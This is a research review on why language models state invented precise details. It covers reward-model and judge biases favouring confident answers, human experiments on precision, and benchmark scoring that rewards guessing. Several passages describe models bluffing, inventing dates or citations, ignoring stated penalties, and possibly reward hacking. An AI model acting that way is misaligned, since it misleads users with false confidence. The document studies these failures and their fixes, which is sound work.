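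A reward model could therefore give broad overviews higher scores and hedged text lower ones, which would favor text that sounds authoritative and seems to cover everything. The table lists what each comparison varied, using a birth date as the example where it fits.

| Answers compared | What differs | Which scored higher | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer is 1958" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 1958" | A hedge | The plain answer | Fein and colleagues |
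| The same answer with a confidence of 9 and of 2 | Stated confidence | The answer with 9 | Leng and colleagues |
| An overview with many broad claims and an answer with a few concrete ones | Breadth and depth | The overview, somewhat more often | Bharadwaj and colleagues |
| Answers with and without made-up supporting details | Unsupported detail | The answer with made-up details | Wang and colleagues, as reported by Lamparth and colleagues |
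| "1958" and "22 March 1958", when only the year is right | Granularity | Not tested | None |

None of these audits made the comparison in the last row, which matters most for unsupported detail. The example comes from ChatGPT's answers about Mark Bils. If reward models score the false date higher than the year, training on them rewards guessing. If they score the year higher, preference training may not contribute to invented dates.

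A useful test would also compare the year with the correct full date. People who know the date should prefer the correct full version, so a reward model can reasonably score it above the year alone. The model would be at fault if its score rose just as much when the added detail was false. This seems likely for obscure facts, because a reward model that never learned Bils's birthday cannot tell which day in 1958 is correct. The answer lists in GRANOLA-EQ could supply material for this test.

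### Model judges

Developers increasingly use model judges instead of human raters, both to label preference data and to score finished models. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated search for these judges' biases. A larger teacher model rewrites wrong answers to make them more tempting, and the judge compares them with correct ones. When the judge picks a wrong answer, it has to explain its choice, and the teacher looks for a bias in the explanation. The search keeps a proposed bias if rewriting wrong answers to exploit it raises the judge's error rate on JudgeBench, a test in which one answer of each pair is objectively correct.

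For a small judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the search confirmed 48 biases. One was a "specificity bias", a preference for specific information even where general information would be more relevant. Another was a "falsifiability bias", a preference for detailed and specific answers, even false or unverifiable ones, over answers that are more accurate but less detailed, which is almost exactly the comparison missing from the audits of reward models.

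This is weak evidence, however. The judge was wrong on 48.6 percent of the original pairs, so it was close to guessing even without any attempt to mislead it, and any increase in errors counted as a bias. The same list includes a "simplification bias" toward simple explanations even when a more detailed one is more accurate, and a "clarity bias" toward concise answers with less detail. A judge with all of these biases has no clear overall preference for specifics.

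Qwen3-8B, a better judge, provides somewhat stronger evidence. It was wrong on 36.7 percent of the original pairs, and on 46.8 percent after the teacher rewrote the wrong answers to exploit an "elaboration bias". Lai and colleagues define this bias, for other judges, as a preference for detail that adds nothing.

Elaborate answers are usually longer, so length may explain part of this result. In a check on two other judges, rewriting wrong answers raised the error rate by about 21 percentage points, but the increase was only about 2 points when the researchers cut the rewritten answers to roughly their original length. Shortening the answers also removed some of their content, so length may not account for the whole difference, but the effect of detail alone could be small.

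Hedges have a clearer effect on model judges. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, added expressions of certainty and doubt to answers and asked judges, including GPT-4o, to assess them. The judges marked answers down for both, but more for doubt. The OpenAssistant reward model likewise scored plain statements highest and hedges lowest. If developers use such judges to label preference data, the labels will be biased against hedges even if no person objected to them.

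### Repairs to reward models

Developers can try to correct these biases by changing a reward model's training examples before using it to train other models. Leng and colleagues made two copies of each answer in a pair, one with a high confidence score and one with a low confidence score. They then trained the reward model further to score the high-confidence copy above the low-confidence copy for better answers and below it for worse answers.

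Their second method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores while the language model trains:

adjusted reward = *r* + 2(*r* − average)(confidence − 0.5)

Here *r* is the reward for the answer with its confidence score removed, "average" is a running average of recent rewards, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1. If an answer has a reward of 3, its adjusted reward is 4.6 when the model stated a confidence of 0.9 and 1.4 when it stated 0.1. If an answer has a reward of 0, its adjusted reward is −0.8 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.8 at 0.1. High confidence therefore raises the reward only when the answer is better than average.

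The researchers tested both methods on two language models and six sets of questions. Ordinary reinforcement learning had made the models' stated confidence less accurate. Both methods improved it without lowering the share of correct answers overall. The researchers measured this improvement with expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between that confidence and the share that are correct. On school mathematics problems, the first method reduced this error by 6.44 percentage points for Llama 3 8B and raised the share of correct answers by 2.73 points.

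Neither method uses an answer key, which makes them easier to apply but limits them, because they tie confidence to the reward model's scores or the raters' judgments. If a reward model scores an invented date highly, the adjusted reward will make the language model more likely to state that date with high confidence. The training experiments discussed later include methods that reward calibrated answers by checking them against the truth.

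Bharadwaj and colleagues also took training pairs in which neither answer was vague, had GPT-4o make the rejected answer vague, and trained the reward models to score the chosen answer above it. With 1,000 such pairs, the models' disagreement with people about vagueness fell by almost 23 percentage points, though with only 100 test pairs the true reduction could be from 9 to 36 points. Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

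This repair could make unsupported detail more common. The vague answer is the wrong choice in every added pair, and no pair favors an answer that stays general because the model lacks the details. A reward model could therefore learn that less detail is always worse. The researchers did not test this, and the vague overviews may differ enough from coarse answers that the reward model would not learn to penalize coarse answers too.

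Fein and colleagues edited the reward models' activations instead. They averaged the final activations for hedged answers, subtracted the average for plain ones, and treated the difference as the direction that represents hedging. Removing the part of each activation that lies along this direction reduced the penalty for hedges in all five models, and average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1 percent.

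After the repair, every reward model scored unhedged answers higher on questions where it could identify the correct answer, and hedged answers higher where it could not. The original bias had apparently hidden a usable signal of the reward model's uncertainty. The results of a similar repair for stated confidence depended on the model and the strength of the repair. At full strength, it raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.27 to 0.10 in another. At half strength, it raised the second model's correlation to 0.33.

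*RewardExplainer* (2026) searches automatically for biases in a reward model by generating explanations of its scores and testing them on altered answers. In 50 pairs of answers, it identified six cues that a language model might exploit, including redundant elaboration, prestigious language and "quantified uncertainty". The last cue suggests that doubt expressed as a number may affect a reward model differently from "I'm not sure".

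### From reward models to the models they train

A language model trained with a biased reward model does not necessarily pick up the bias. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small chat model, with the same Skywork reward model that had scored invented details highly. After 600 training steps, the language model's average stated confidence was 80 percent, compared with 81 percent before, and its accuracy on trivia questions was still 56 percent.

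The researchers also tested a penalty for long answers, a common remedy for wordiness. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170 and stated confidence rose to 84 percent, while accuracy fell to 41 percent on trivia but did not fall on multiple-choice questions. The researchers suggest that a length penalty discourages hedges, which take up words, and pushes the model toward confident answers, which the reward model already scores higher. They did not count hedges, so this explanation remains untested. When another group used a similar penalty with a different reward model, the language model instead began to refuse too many requests.

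Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether a repair has removed a bias or only shifted the pressure to another feature, because the same scores can occur in either case, depending on which language model the developer trains next. None of the 30 published repairs they reviewed, including those of Leng and Fein, came with enough evidence to tell which had happened.

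Confidence did not change in the run without a penalty, whereas Leng and colleagues found that preference training raised it. The two results may be compatible, because Leng and colleagues compared models before and after their first preference training, while Meta had already post-trained Llama 3.2 3B before this experiment began. Any increase in confidence from that earlier training would already be included in the 81 percent.

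## Experiments on how people judge precise and hedged answers

None of the reward-model audits compared a correct year with a full date in which only the year is correct. Psychologists have run similar comparisons with people, and the results depend heavily on whether the person judging an answer already knows the truth. Chatbot users who ask for a date don't know it, and neither do raters who compare two answers without looking anything up.

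### Narrow misses and wide hits

Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked people to rank estimates of uncertain quantities. For the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987, one estimate was 140 to 150 and the other was 50 to 300. The researchers told participants the correct answer, 159, which only the wide estimate included, but 90 percent still preferred the narrow one.

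Yaniv and Foster explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. They measure inaccuracy as the distance between the truth and the middle of the estimate, divided by the estimate's width. Informativeness falls as the width grows, roughly with its logarithm. A simple version of the model adds the two into a penalty, and people prefer the estimate with the lower one:

penalty = |*t* − *m*|/*g* + α ln *g*

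Here *t* is the truth, *m* the middle of the estimate, *g* its width, and α the weight a person puts on informativeness. The penalty is 1.4 + 2.3α for "140 to 150" and 0.06 + 5.5α for "50 to 300", so the narrow estimate has the lower penalty if α is above about 0.42.

Because the model divides by the width, it also penalizes false precision. *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (Yaniv and Foster, 1990) gives the example of two men, one who promises to come at "5:00 pm" and another who promises to come at "fivish". Both arrive at 5:15, but the first seems later because he committed to a more exact time.

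The United Nations result therefore does not show that people would forgive an invented birthday. Einstein was born on 14 March 1879. With α at 0.5 and widths in days, the answer "1879" has a penalty of about 3.3. "10 March 1879" misses by four days and has a penalty of 4, but a random day in 1879 would miss by 124 days on average, for a penalty of about 124. Applying a model of numerical ranges to dates is a stretch, and a reader might give some credit for the correct year. But a made-up day is rarely close to the true one, and "1879" is far more useful than the United Nations range of "50 to 300".

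### How people choose the precision of their own answers

People who answer questions face the same trade-off. In *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) gave students 40 questions with numerical answers, such as when the Berlin Wall fell. The students answered each question twice, for example with a two-year range and a ten-year range. They then imagined themselves as expert witnesses before a government committee and chose which answer to give.

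In the first experiment, 32 percent of the narrow answers and 75 percent of the wide ones were correct. The students chose the narrow answer for 41 percent of the questions. Half of the narrow answers they chose were correct, compared with 21 percent of those they did not choose, so they were evidently using some sense of what they knew.

In two further experiments, the students also rated their confidence. Their choices mostly followed a simple rule, which was to give the narrow answer if their confidence in it passed a threshold and the wide one otherwise. To see whether incentives move the threshold, Goldsmith and colleagues paid one shekel for a correct wide answer and either two or five for a correct narrow one, and charged one shekel for any error. The higher reward lowered the average threshold from 74 to 58 percent and raised the share of narrow answers from 19 to 29 percent. The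 rule predicted about 90 percent of the choices.

The students knew just as much under either reward, so the result is a human parallel to the claim that scoring rules make models guess. However, the students gave the narrow answer less often than the money justified. At the higher reward, even a student certain of the wide answer would have earned more on average by giving the narrow one whenever their confidence in it exceeded 33 percent.

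The students were overconfident, averaging 45 percent confidence in narrow answers that were right 28 percent of the time. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, they had about a 75 percent chance of picking out the correct one, which is within the range of 70 to 85 percent that Yona and colleagues report for language models. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but people and models may differ more in how they use their knowledge of their limits than in how accurate that knowledge is. The experiment also made it easy for the students to use that knowledge by offering them a coarse answer.

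People are worse at choosing how precise to be when they know very little. In *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let 24 students answer with a range of any width, as if helping a friend. The students didn't widen their answers to hard questions enough to feel as sure of them as of the easier ones. Their confidence averaged 60 percent on hard questions and 71 percent on easier ones, and their accuracy was 37 percent on hard questions and 63 percent on easier ones.

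The researchers conclude that people also have a minimum standard of informativeness. Someone with no idea when Disney released *Snow White and the Seven Dwarfs* might have to say "sometime between 1880 and 1970" to be reasonably sure of being right, which would sound ridiculous. When no answer is both safe and informative, people often give one they doubt. Further results suggest that they prefer to answer "don't know" when that option is available. Like language models, then, people give unsupported details, at least when they feel obliged to answer.

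### Precision as a sign of confidence

*Show Me the Numbers* (Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer, 2014) tested what precise numbers suggest to people who have not been told the correct answers. According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, 187 undergraduates read answers to ten questions and judged how confident each answerer was. They rated people who wrote figures like "2,611 miles" as more confident than people who wrote figures like "2,600 miles".

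In a second experiment, 163 people played a game modelled on the television show *The Price Is Right*. They saw audience members suggest either round prices, such as $60, or precise ones, such as $63, and then chose whom to consult in later rounds. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* reports that players clearly preferred the more precise advisors. An exact figure can therefore sound confident without a word such as "certainly".

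People take confidence as a sign of knowledge. In experiments by Paul Price and Eric Stone, described in Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), people thought a more confident advisor had made more correct judgments, even when the advisor had not.

It is often reasonable to treat a person's precision as a sign of accuracy. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that estimates with more significant figures tended to be more accurate, and that precision carried information beyond the speaker's stated confidence. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997), 44 students answered 42 questions at whatever precision felt comfortable. Excluding answers that covered the whole possible range, only 46 percent contained the truth. But the errors were usually about as large as the width of the stated range, and fewer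 than 2 percent were more than ten times as large, so someone who names a decade may be wrong by a decade or two but rarely by more than a century.

A model that has learned only the year of an event but gives a made-up exact date breaks this pattern, because its answer implies accuracy to the day while its typical error is more than a hundred days. Readers who have learned from other people how to interpret precision will therefore greatly underestimate the error.

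Zhang and Schwarz (2013) report that precision stops influencing people's judgments when they have reason to doubt a speaker's expertise, trustworthiness or willingness to cooperate. An exact date may therefore impress readers less if they distrust chatbots.

### Why extra detail can make a claim seem likelier

Adding a detail to a claim cannot make the claim more probable. The probability that both A and B are true is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A, and the second factor is at most 1. People who judge the combination more probable than A alone commit the conjunction fallacy.

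In the best-known demonstration, from 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with discrimination and social justice. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85 percent of participants chose the second. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge how well a description fits, and that the added detail improves the fit.

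In another of the 1983 experiments, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. A separate group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break, and gave higher estimates. Some critics of the bank teller experiment reply that participants take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, since a cooperative speaker would have mentioned that she was one. This cannot explain the forecasters' estimates, because neither group saw the other version.

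The fallacy probably does little to explain why anyone would prefer "10 March 1879" to "1879", because the day and month don't give a reason for the birth year the way the invasion gave a reason for the break. It applies better to an invented cause, motive or supporting study, which can make a false account coherent.

People favor narrow claims even when picking one costs them money. Yaniv and Foster describe experiments by Maya Bar-Hillel and Efrat Neter, who had participants read about a person and predict, for example, whether the person belonged to the physics department or to the natural sciences generally. Many predicted the department, although the broader answer was bound to be right at least as often. In one of the studies, the broader answer would also have earned them more on average.

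### How annotators rate assertive answers

People who rate AI answers also tend to favor confidence. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of paid annotators score news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5 for overall quality, while another group marked specific errors in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score more than any other fault, and factual errors lowered it much less. This suggests that annotators may penalize a false answer less than a missing one, although most refusals of this kind are not admissions of ignorance.

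The researchers then gave the models hidden instructions to write either in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". They carefully checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error to estimate the true error rates. Annotators missed factual errors in all kinds of answers, but missed more in assertive ones.

The cautious answers are especially relevant to coarse answers because Hosking and colleagues noticed that they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Annotators marked more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer.

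Assertiveness and quality ratings had a 0.68 correlation. This does not show that assertiveness caused the high ratings, since better answers may also sound more assertive. A model told to write as if unfamiliar with a topic may leave out useful content. That could be why the association looks so much stronger than the slight bias against hedges that Zhou and colleagues found in preference data.

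### What users infer from a model's wording

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, compared models' internal confidence with the confidence of people who read their answers. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was correct. With the models' usual explanations, participants overestimated the models' accuracy. Participants were also worse than the models' own confidence scores at separating right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made participants more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

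The researchers then rewrote the explanations to match the model's confidence, with openings such as "I'm not sure" when confidence was low. Both gaps narrowed, so readers can evidently use hedges that track how likely the model is to be right. The hedges that Sadi and colleagues counted would help much less, because they tracked correctness only weakly.

Hedges can also reduce reliance on wrong answers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions using a fictional AI search engine. Participants who saw answers hedged in the first person trusted the engine less, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. An impersonal "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. First-person hedging is commercially difficult because it also lowered users' opinion of the product.

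Expressing doubt does not always reduce trust. In *Confronting verbalized uncertainty*, Xu, Song and Lee (2025) had 156 people play the word game Codenames with advice from a language model. People whose model expressed a medium level of doubt trusted it more, were more satisfied and played better than those whose model expressed a high or low level. A word game has low stakes and quick feedback, so the result may not carry over to questions of fact.

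### When people accept uncertainty

People may object to unsure speakers more than to uncertain statements. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* describes experiments by Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons on sports predictions. Participants rated confident advisors above those who said they were not sure. But they did not rate advisors lower for giving a probability, such as a 57 percent chance that the Chicago Cubs would win, or a range, such as 197 to 217 points. This suggests that a model might lose less approval by confidently writing "in the late 1870s", which is also a range, than by writing "I'm not sure, but 1879".

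*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who score high on a test of reflective thinking tend to see a highly confident forecaster as incompetent, unless the situation seems to justify the confidence.

People's judgments of credibility can also reverse when they learn of an error. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) had people read testimony from two witnesses, one confident about everything and the other unsure of one detail. Readers at first found the confident witness more credible, but after learning that both had been wrong about that detail, they found the unsure one more credible because she had not claimed to be certain of it.

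Yaniv and Foster point out that listeners reward an informative answer immediately but can reward an accurate one only after they learn the truth. If raters don't check the facts, preference data therefore includes only their immediate reaction. Raters who checked the facts first might prefer "1879" to a false full date, but none of these experiments had people judge the same AI answers both before and after learning the truth.

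## Analyses of how tests score guesses, vague answers and silence

A rater who compares two answers may never check the facts, but a benchmark grader has an answer key, so an invented date scores lower than the right one. Whether it also scores lower than a year alone, such as "1879", or "I don't know" depends on the scoring rule. Under the most common rule, all three can score zero.

Accuracy scoring gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model whose best guess has probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average by answering and 0 by abstaining, so it should answer however small *p* is. Suppose a test asks for 10,000 birthdays that two models know nothing about. A model that always guesses will get about 27 right and 9,973 wrong, and it will rank above a model that always says it doesn't know.

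Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is a better strategy than abstaining on every right-or-wrong test. They assume that the test-taker knows which answers are plausible and that abstentions earn nothing, but not which answer earns the point. Since the list of plausible answers is finite and always includes a correct one, at least one of them must have some chance of being right, and giving that answer earns more on average than abstaining. The proof identifies the best strategy for a given scoring rule but does not establish whether real models follow it.

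Scoring by accuracy alone can distort a ranking, as two OpenAI models show. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, the older model, o4-mini, got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong, and left the rest unanswered. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When Kalai and colleagues told both models always to guess, GPT-5-mini moved ahead, with 21.8 percent right compared with 20.2 percent for o4-mini. Only about one in ten of GPT-5-mini's additional answers was correct.

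Right-or-wrong scoring rewards detail only when the answer key requires it. If the grader accepts "1879" for a birth date, the year is a better answer than the full date because it is more likely to be right, and "the 19th century" is better still if the grader accepts it. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in an exam by writing "September 30" when they could honestly write only "Sometime in autumn". They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, because Kalai was born in autumn.

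### Penalties for wrong answers

A test can discourage guessing by deducting *L* points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). Calling this threshold *t* and solving for the penalty gives

*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

A test designer who wants models to answer only when they are more than 75 percent sure should deduct 3 points per error. A threshold of 50 percent needs a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90 percent needs a penalty of 9. On a multiple-choice question with five options, a penalty of a quarter of a point sets the threshold at 20 percent, which is just enough to make a blind guess worthless on average.

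The designer can get the same effect by rewarding abstention. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0, a model should again answer only when it is more than 75 percent sure. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and multiplying by four gives 1, 0 and −3, which are the scores in the penalty version.

The idea is much older than language models. The engineer C. K. Chow published the rule for automatic recognition systems in 1970. Kalai and colleagues list human exams that deduct points for errors or once did, including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine and earlier versions of the American SAT. They add the proposal that the question itself should state the penalty, and they call such a question an open rubric. With a closed rubric, the test-taker has to guess how the grader will treat errors and abstentions.

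The rule works only if the model's confidence roughly matches its accuracy. If a model is 90 percent confident in its answers but right only 60 percent of the time, it will answer the questions on a test with a 75 percent threshold and lose an average of 0.6 points on each, a worse score than if it had left the whole test blank.

### Credit for less precise answers

The same calculation can cover how precise an answer should be. On Ellinger and Groh's scale for dates, a correct day earns 1, a correct year 0.54 and a correct decade 0.36. An error at any level costs 1 point and an abstention earns 0. Suppose a model is 40 percent sure of the day a person was born, 90 percent sure of the year and 99 percent sure of the decade. Its expected scores are:

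- **Day:** 0.40 × 1 − 0.60 × 1 = −0.20
- **Year:** 0.90 × 0.54 − 0.10 × 1 = 0.39
- **Decade:** 0.99 × 0.36 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.35

The year wins narrowly over the decade, and the exact day is worse than saying nothing. Other scoring rules lead to other choices, even though the model's knowledge stays the same:

| Scoring rule | Day | Year | Decade | "I don't know" | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
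| Credit for the exact date only, errors free | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Day |
| Credit for the exact date only, errors cost 1 | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 0 | "I don't know" |
| Graded credit, errors free | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0 | Year |
| Graded credit, errors cost 1 | −0.20 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0 | Year |
| Graded credit, errors cost 9 | −5.00 | −0.41 | 0.27 | 0 | Decade |

The second row has a penalty but no partial credit. A correct year or decade earns 0, so the model withholds even a year it is 90 percent sure of. In this example, partial credit without a penalty makes the year the best choice. With both, as the penalty rises, the model switches first to the decade and then to silence.

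The formula also shows when a model should add a detail. Suppose the correct year earns *G* points, the correct day earns 1 and a wrong answer loses *L*. The day has the higher expected score if its chance of being right, given that the year is right, exceeds (*G* + *L*)/(1 + *L*). That threshold is 54 percent when wrong answers lose nothing, 77 percent when they lose 1 point and 95 percent when they lose 9. In the example the chance is 0.40/0.90, or 44 percent, so the year has the higher expected score at every penalty.

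The choice of scoring rule can change which of two models looks better. Ellinger and Groh compared Qwen3.5-9B with a version they had trained to give less specific answers when unsure, and scored the same answers about dates in two ways. When errors earned 0, the original model scored slightly higher, at 0.59 to 0.57. When errors lost 1 point, the retrained version scored much higher, at 0.37 to 0.20.

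Giving every error the same penalty is a simplification, because a date that is one day off loses as many points as one in the wrong century. Kalai and colleagues also note that the harm of an error depends on context. Inventing a capacity limit for an elevator does more harm than inventing an acronym, and overstating the number on a capacity sign does more harm than making a small mistake while helping a student study.

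### What popular benchmarks reward

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined four influential leaderboards and the ten benchmarks behind them. Nine of the ten benchmarks score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The nine include multiple-choice science questions (GPQA), competition mathematics (MATH), software repairs (SWE-bench) and very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam).

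The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer. Several of the other benchmarks also use language models as graders, and Kalai and colleagues note that these graders sometimes accept long, wrong answers, which further rewards bluffing.

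Kalai and colleagues chose a small sample of ten benchmarks for their influence. One of the leaderboards, HELM, belongs to a project with hundreds of tests, some of which give credit for "I don't know". But developers pay most attention to the ten, and the researchers found several of them in Google's and OpenAI's reports on their models and in Stanford's annual AI Index.

The survey is better evidence about abstaining than about precision. A multiple-choice question doesn't allow a less precise answer, and a software repair either passes its tests or fails them. Few of the ten benchmarks ask for facts that a model could give less precisely, such as a year instead of a day. These tests could make models too specific about dates and names only if a habit of guessing carries over from mathematics, code and multiple choice to ordinary questions, and the survey cannot show whether it does.

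### The open-rubric experiment

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether scoring affects the incentive to adopt a fix. They gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a consistency check. For the check, the model answers each question twice and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

The prompt contained only the question in the ordinary version of the test, and the open-rubric version added how much credit an abstention would earn. The table gives results without and with the check. The error rates can be calculated from the published scores, and the last column uses the equivalent scale on which an error loses 1 point.

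| Model | Accuracy, ordinary prompt | Errors, ordinary prompt | Accuracy, told to guess | Score, told the penalty is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.44 → 0.14 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.47 → 0.15 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.30 → 0.20 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

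With the ordinary prompt, the check removed about two-thirds of GPT-5's errors but lowered its accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42. A developer who judged the check by accuracy alone would reject it. With an open rubric, the check raised all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero.

The check worked differently when the penalty was zero. The prompt told the models never to abstain, so when a model's two answers disagreed, it picked the better one instead of abstaining. GPT-5's rise from 0.50 to 0.51 therefore reflects the small benefit of choosing between two attempts. It does not mean that a method that abstains can also score higher on accuracy.

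The check also helps when errors are penalized but the prompt does not mention the penalty. With 1 point deducted per error, GPT-5's answers to the ordinary prompt score 0.05 without the check and 0.28 with it. But when the penalty is hidden, developers have to settle on one level of caution, and a model tuned for one test will do badly on another. When the prompt states the penalty, a single model can in principle do best at every penalty, by guessing when errors aren't penalized and holding back when the penalty is high.

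The experiment supports the claim that accuracy scores make a useful fix look harmful, which gives developers an incentive to reject it. It does not show that any developer has rejected such a fix for that reason, or that leaderboards caused the models' habit. All four models were already trained, and the experiment did not vary how developers trained or selected them.

### Whether models follow a stated penalty

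Open rubrics can measure caution only if models take the stated penalty into account. The four models in the experiment abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Without the check, all of them had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

Smaller models respond even less. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using the wording that Kalai and colleagues propose. At a threshold of 75 percent, the models abstained on 20 percent of questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent should have increased the abstention rate but lowered it by 0.8 percentage points, because the models were responding to the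 option to abstain rather than to the threshold.

One possible explanation is that the models could not tell how likely they were to be right. To test this, Moon showed them a candidate answer, told them the probability that it was correct, stated the rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. They had been given the probability, so not knowing it cannot explain this result.

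Earlier tests also found that models abstain too rarely when wrong answers are penalized. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 models on 1,273 medical questions under five penalty conditions and recorded no abstentions. On GPQA, the most responsive model, GPT-4o, abstained on 5 percent of questions at baseline and 21 percent when each error lost 100 points, a penalty that makes answering worthwhile only above 99 percent confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering as the stated penalty rose, although they would have scored better by abstaining whenever the confidence they reported was below the threshold set by the penalty.

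A single abstention rate under an open rubric is hard to interpret because the wording of the offer to abstain may affect the rate more than the stakes do. Moon recommends also reporting whether a model's decisions change with the threshold and which questions it answers.

### Whether scoring causes the habit

In OpenAI's announcement of the preprint, Kalai and colleagues write that "evaluations themselves do not directly cause hallucinations", a more modest claim than critics sometimes attribute to the company. They argue that the errors begin in pretraining and that the way tests are scored explains why later training has not removed them. A developer who compares two versions of a model by accuracy will tend to keep the one that guesses more, even if nobody intends to reward guessing.

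This account is plausible but hard for outsiders to test, because companies rarely publish the versions they discard. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and a reward for guessing as causes, but do not separate the two by experiment. Naboulsi tried to do so with 900 questions about court cases, scientific papers and medical research. Some questions had a real but obscure source, and others had none. A model that has not memorized the obscure source cannot give a correct citation for either kind of question, so a difference in how it answers them would suggest a cause other than missing knowledge.

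Across 12 versions of open models, post-training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8 to 56.7 percent. Asking for citations raised the rate far more in post-trained models than in base models, and the effect was larger than that of asking for a longer answer. But the rise after post-training was no greater on the questions where Naboulsi had predicted that models would be most likely to invent citations. Naboulsi concludes that reward is a possible but unproven cause, since models that had only learned to follow instructions would also produce more citations when asked. Testing whether reward is the cause would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

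Part of the study illustrates how careless scoring could favor invented citations. Naboulsi trained a small scoring model on surface features of citations, without any information about whether the cited works existed. It scored the post-trained models' answers higher 86 percent of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. The result does not show whether any company has used such a scorer.

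Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) object more broadly, in *Incentives or Ontology?*, that hallucination results from the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, rather than from incentives. They argue that a transformer can only continue text. Because it cannot withhold an answer and has no representation of what it does not know, they say, better scoring can change its style but not its tendency to make things up. They propose an external program that checks each claim against a database and blocks any it cannot confirm, and they report that it prevented all false answers in their tests.

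No scoring rule can give a model a fact it never learned, but the rest of Ackermann and Emanuilov's argument fits the evidence poorly. "I don't know" is also a continuation of text, and GPT-5-mini left 63 percent of SimpleQA questions unanswered without any external check. Experiments have also found signals of unfamiliar names in models' activations, and strengthening one of those signals made a model decline to answer. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that incentives may reduce how often a model guesses. Their database check works where a database exists, but that does not rule out other remedies.

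### Objections from everyday use

People who ask a chatbot for a date almost never say how much harm a wrong answer would do. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and grant that closed rubrics are closer to ordinary use. A model could follow every stated threshold and still guess whenever nobody states one. They suggest that the threshold could also go into the system message, the standing instructions a company gives its model, so that a company could require more caution for a medical service than for a trivia game. This helps services with one clear purpose, but a general assistant would still need a sensible default, which only a test that leaves the penalty out of the prompt can measure.

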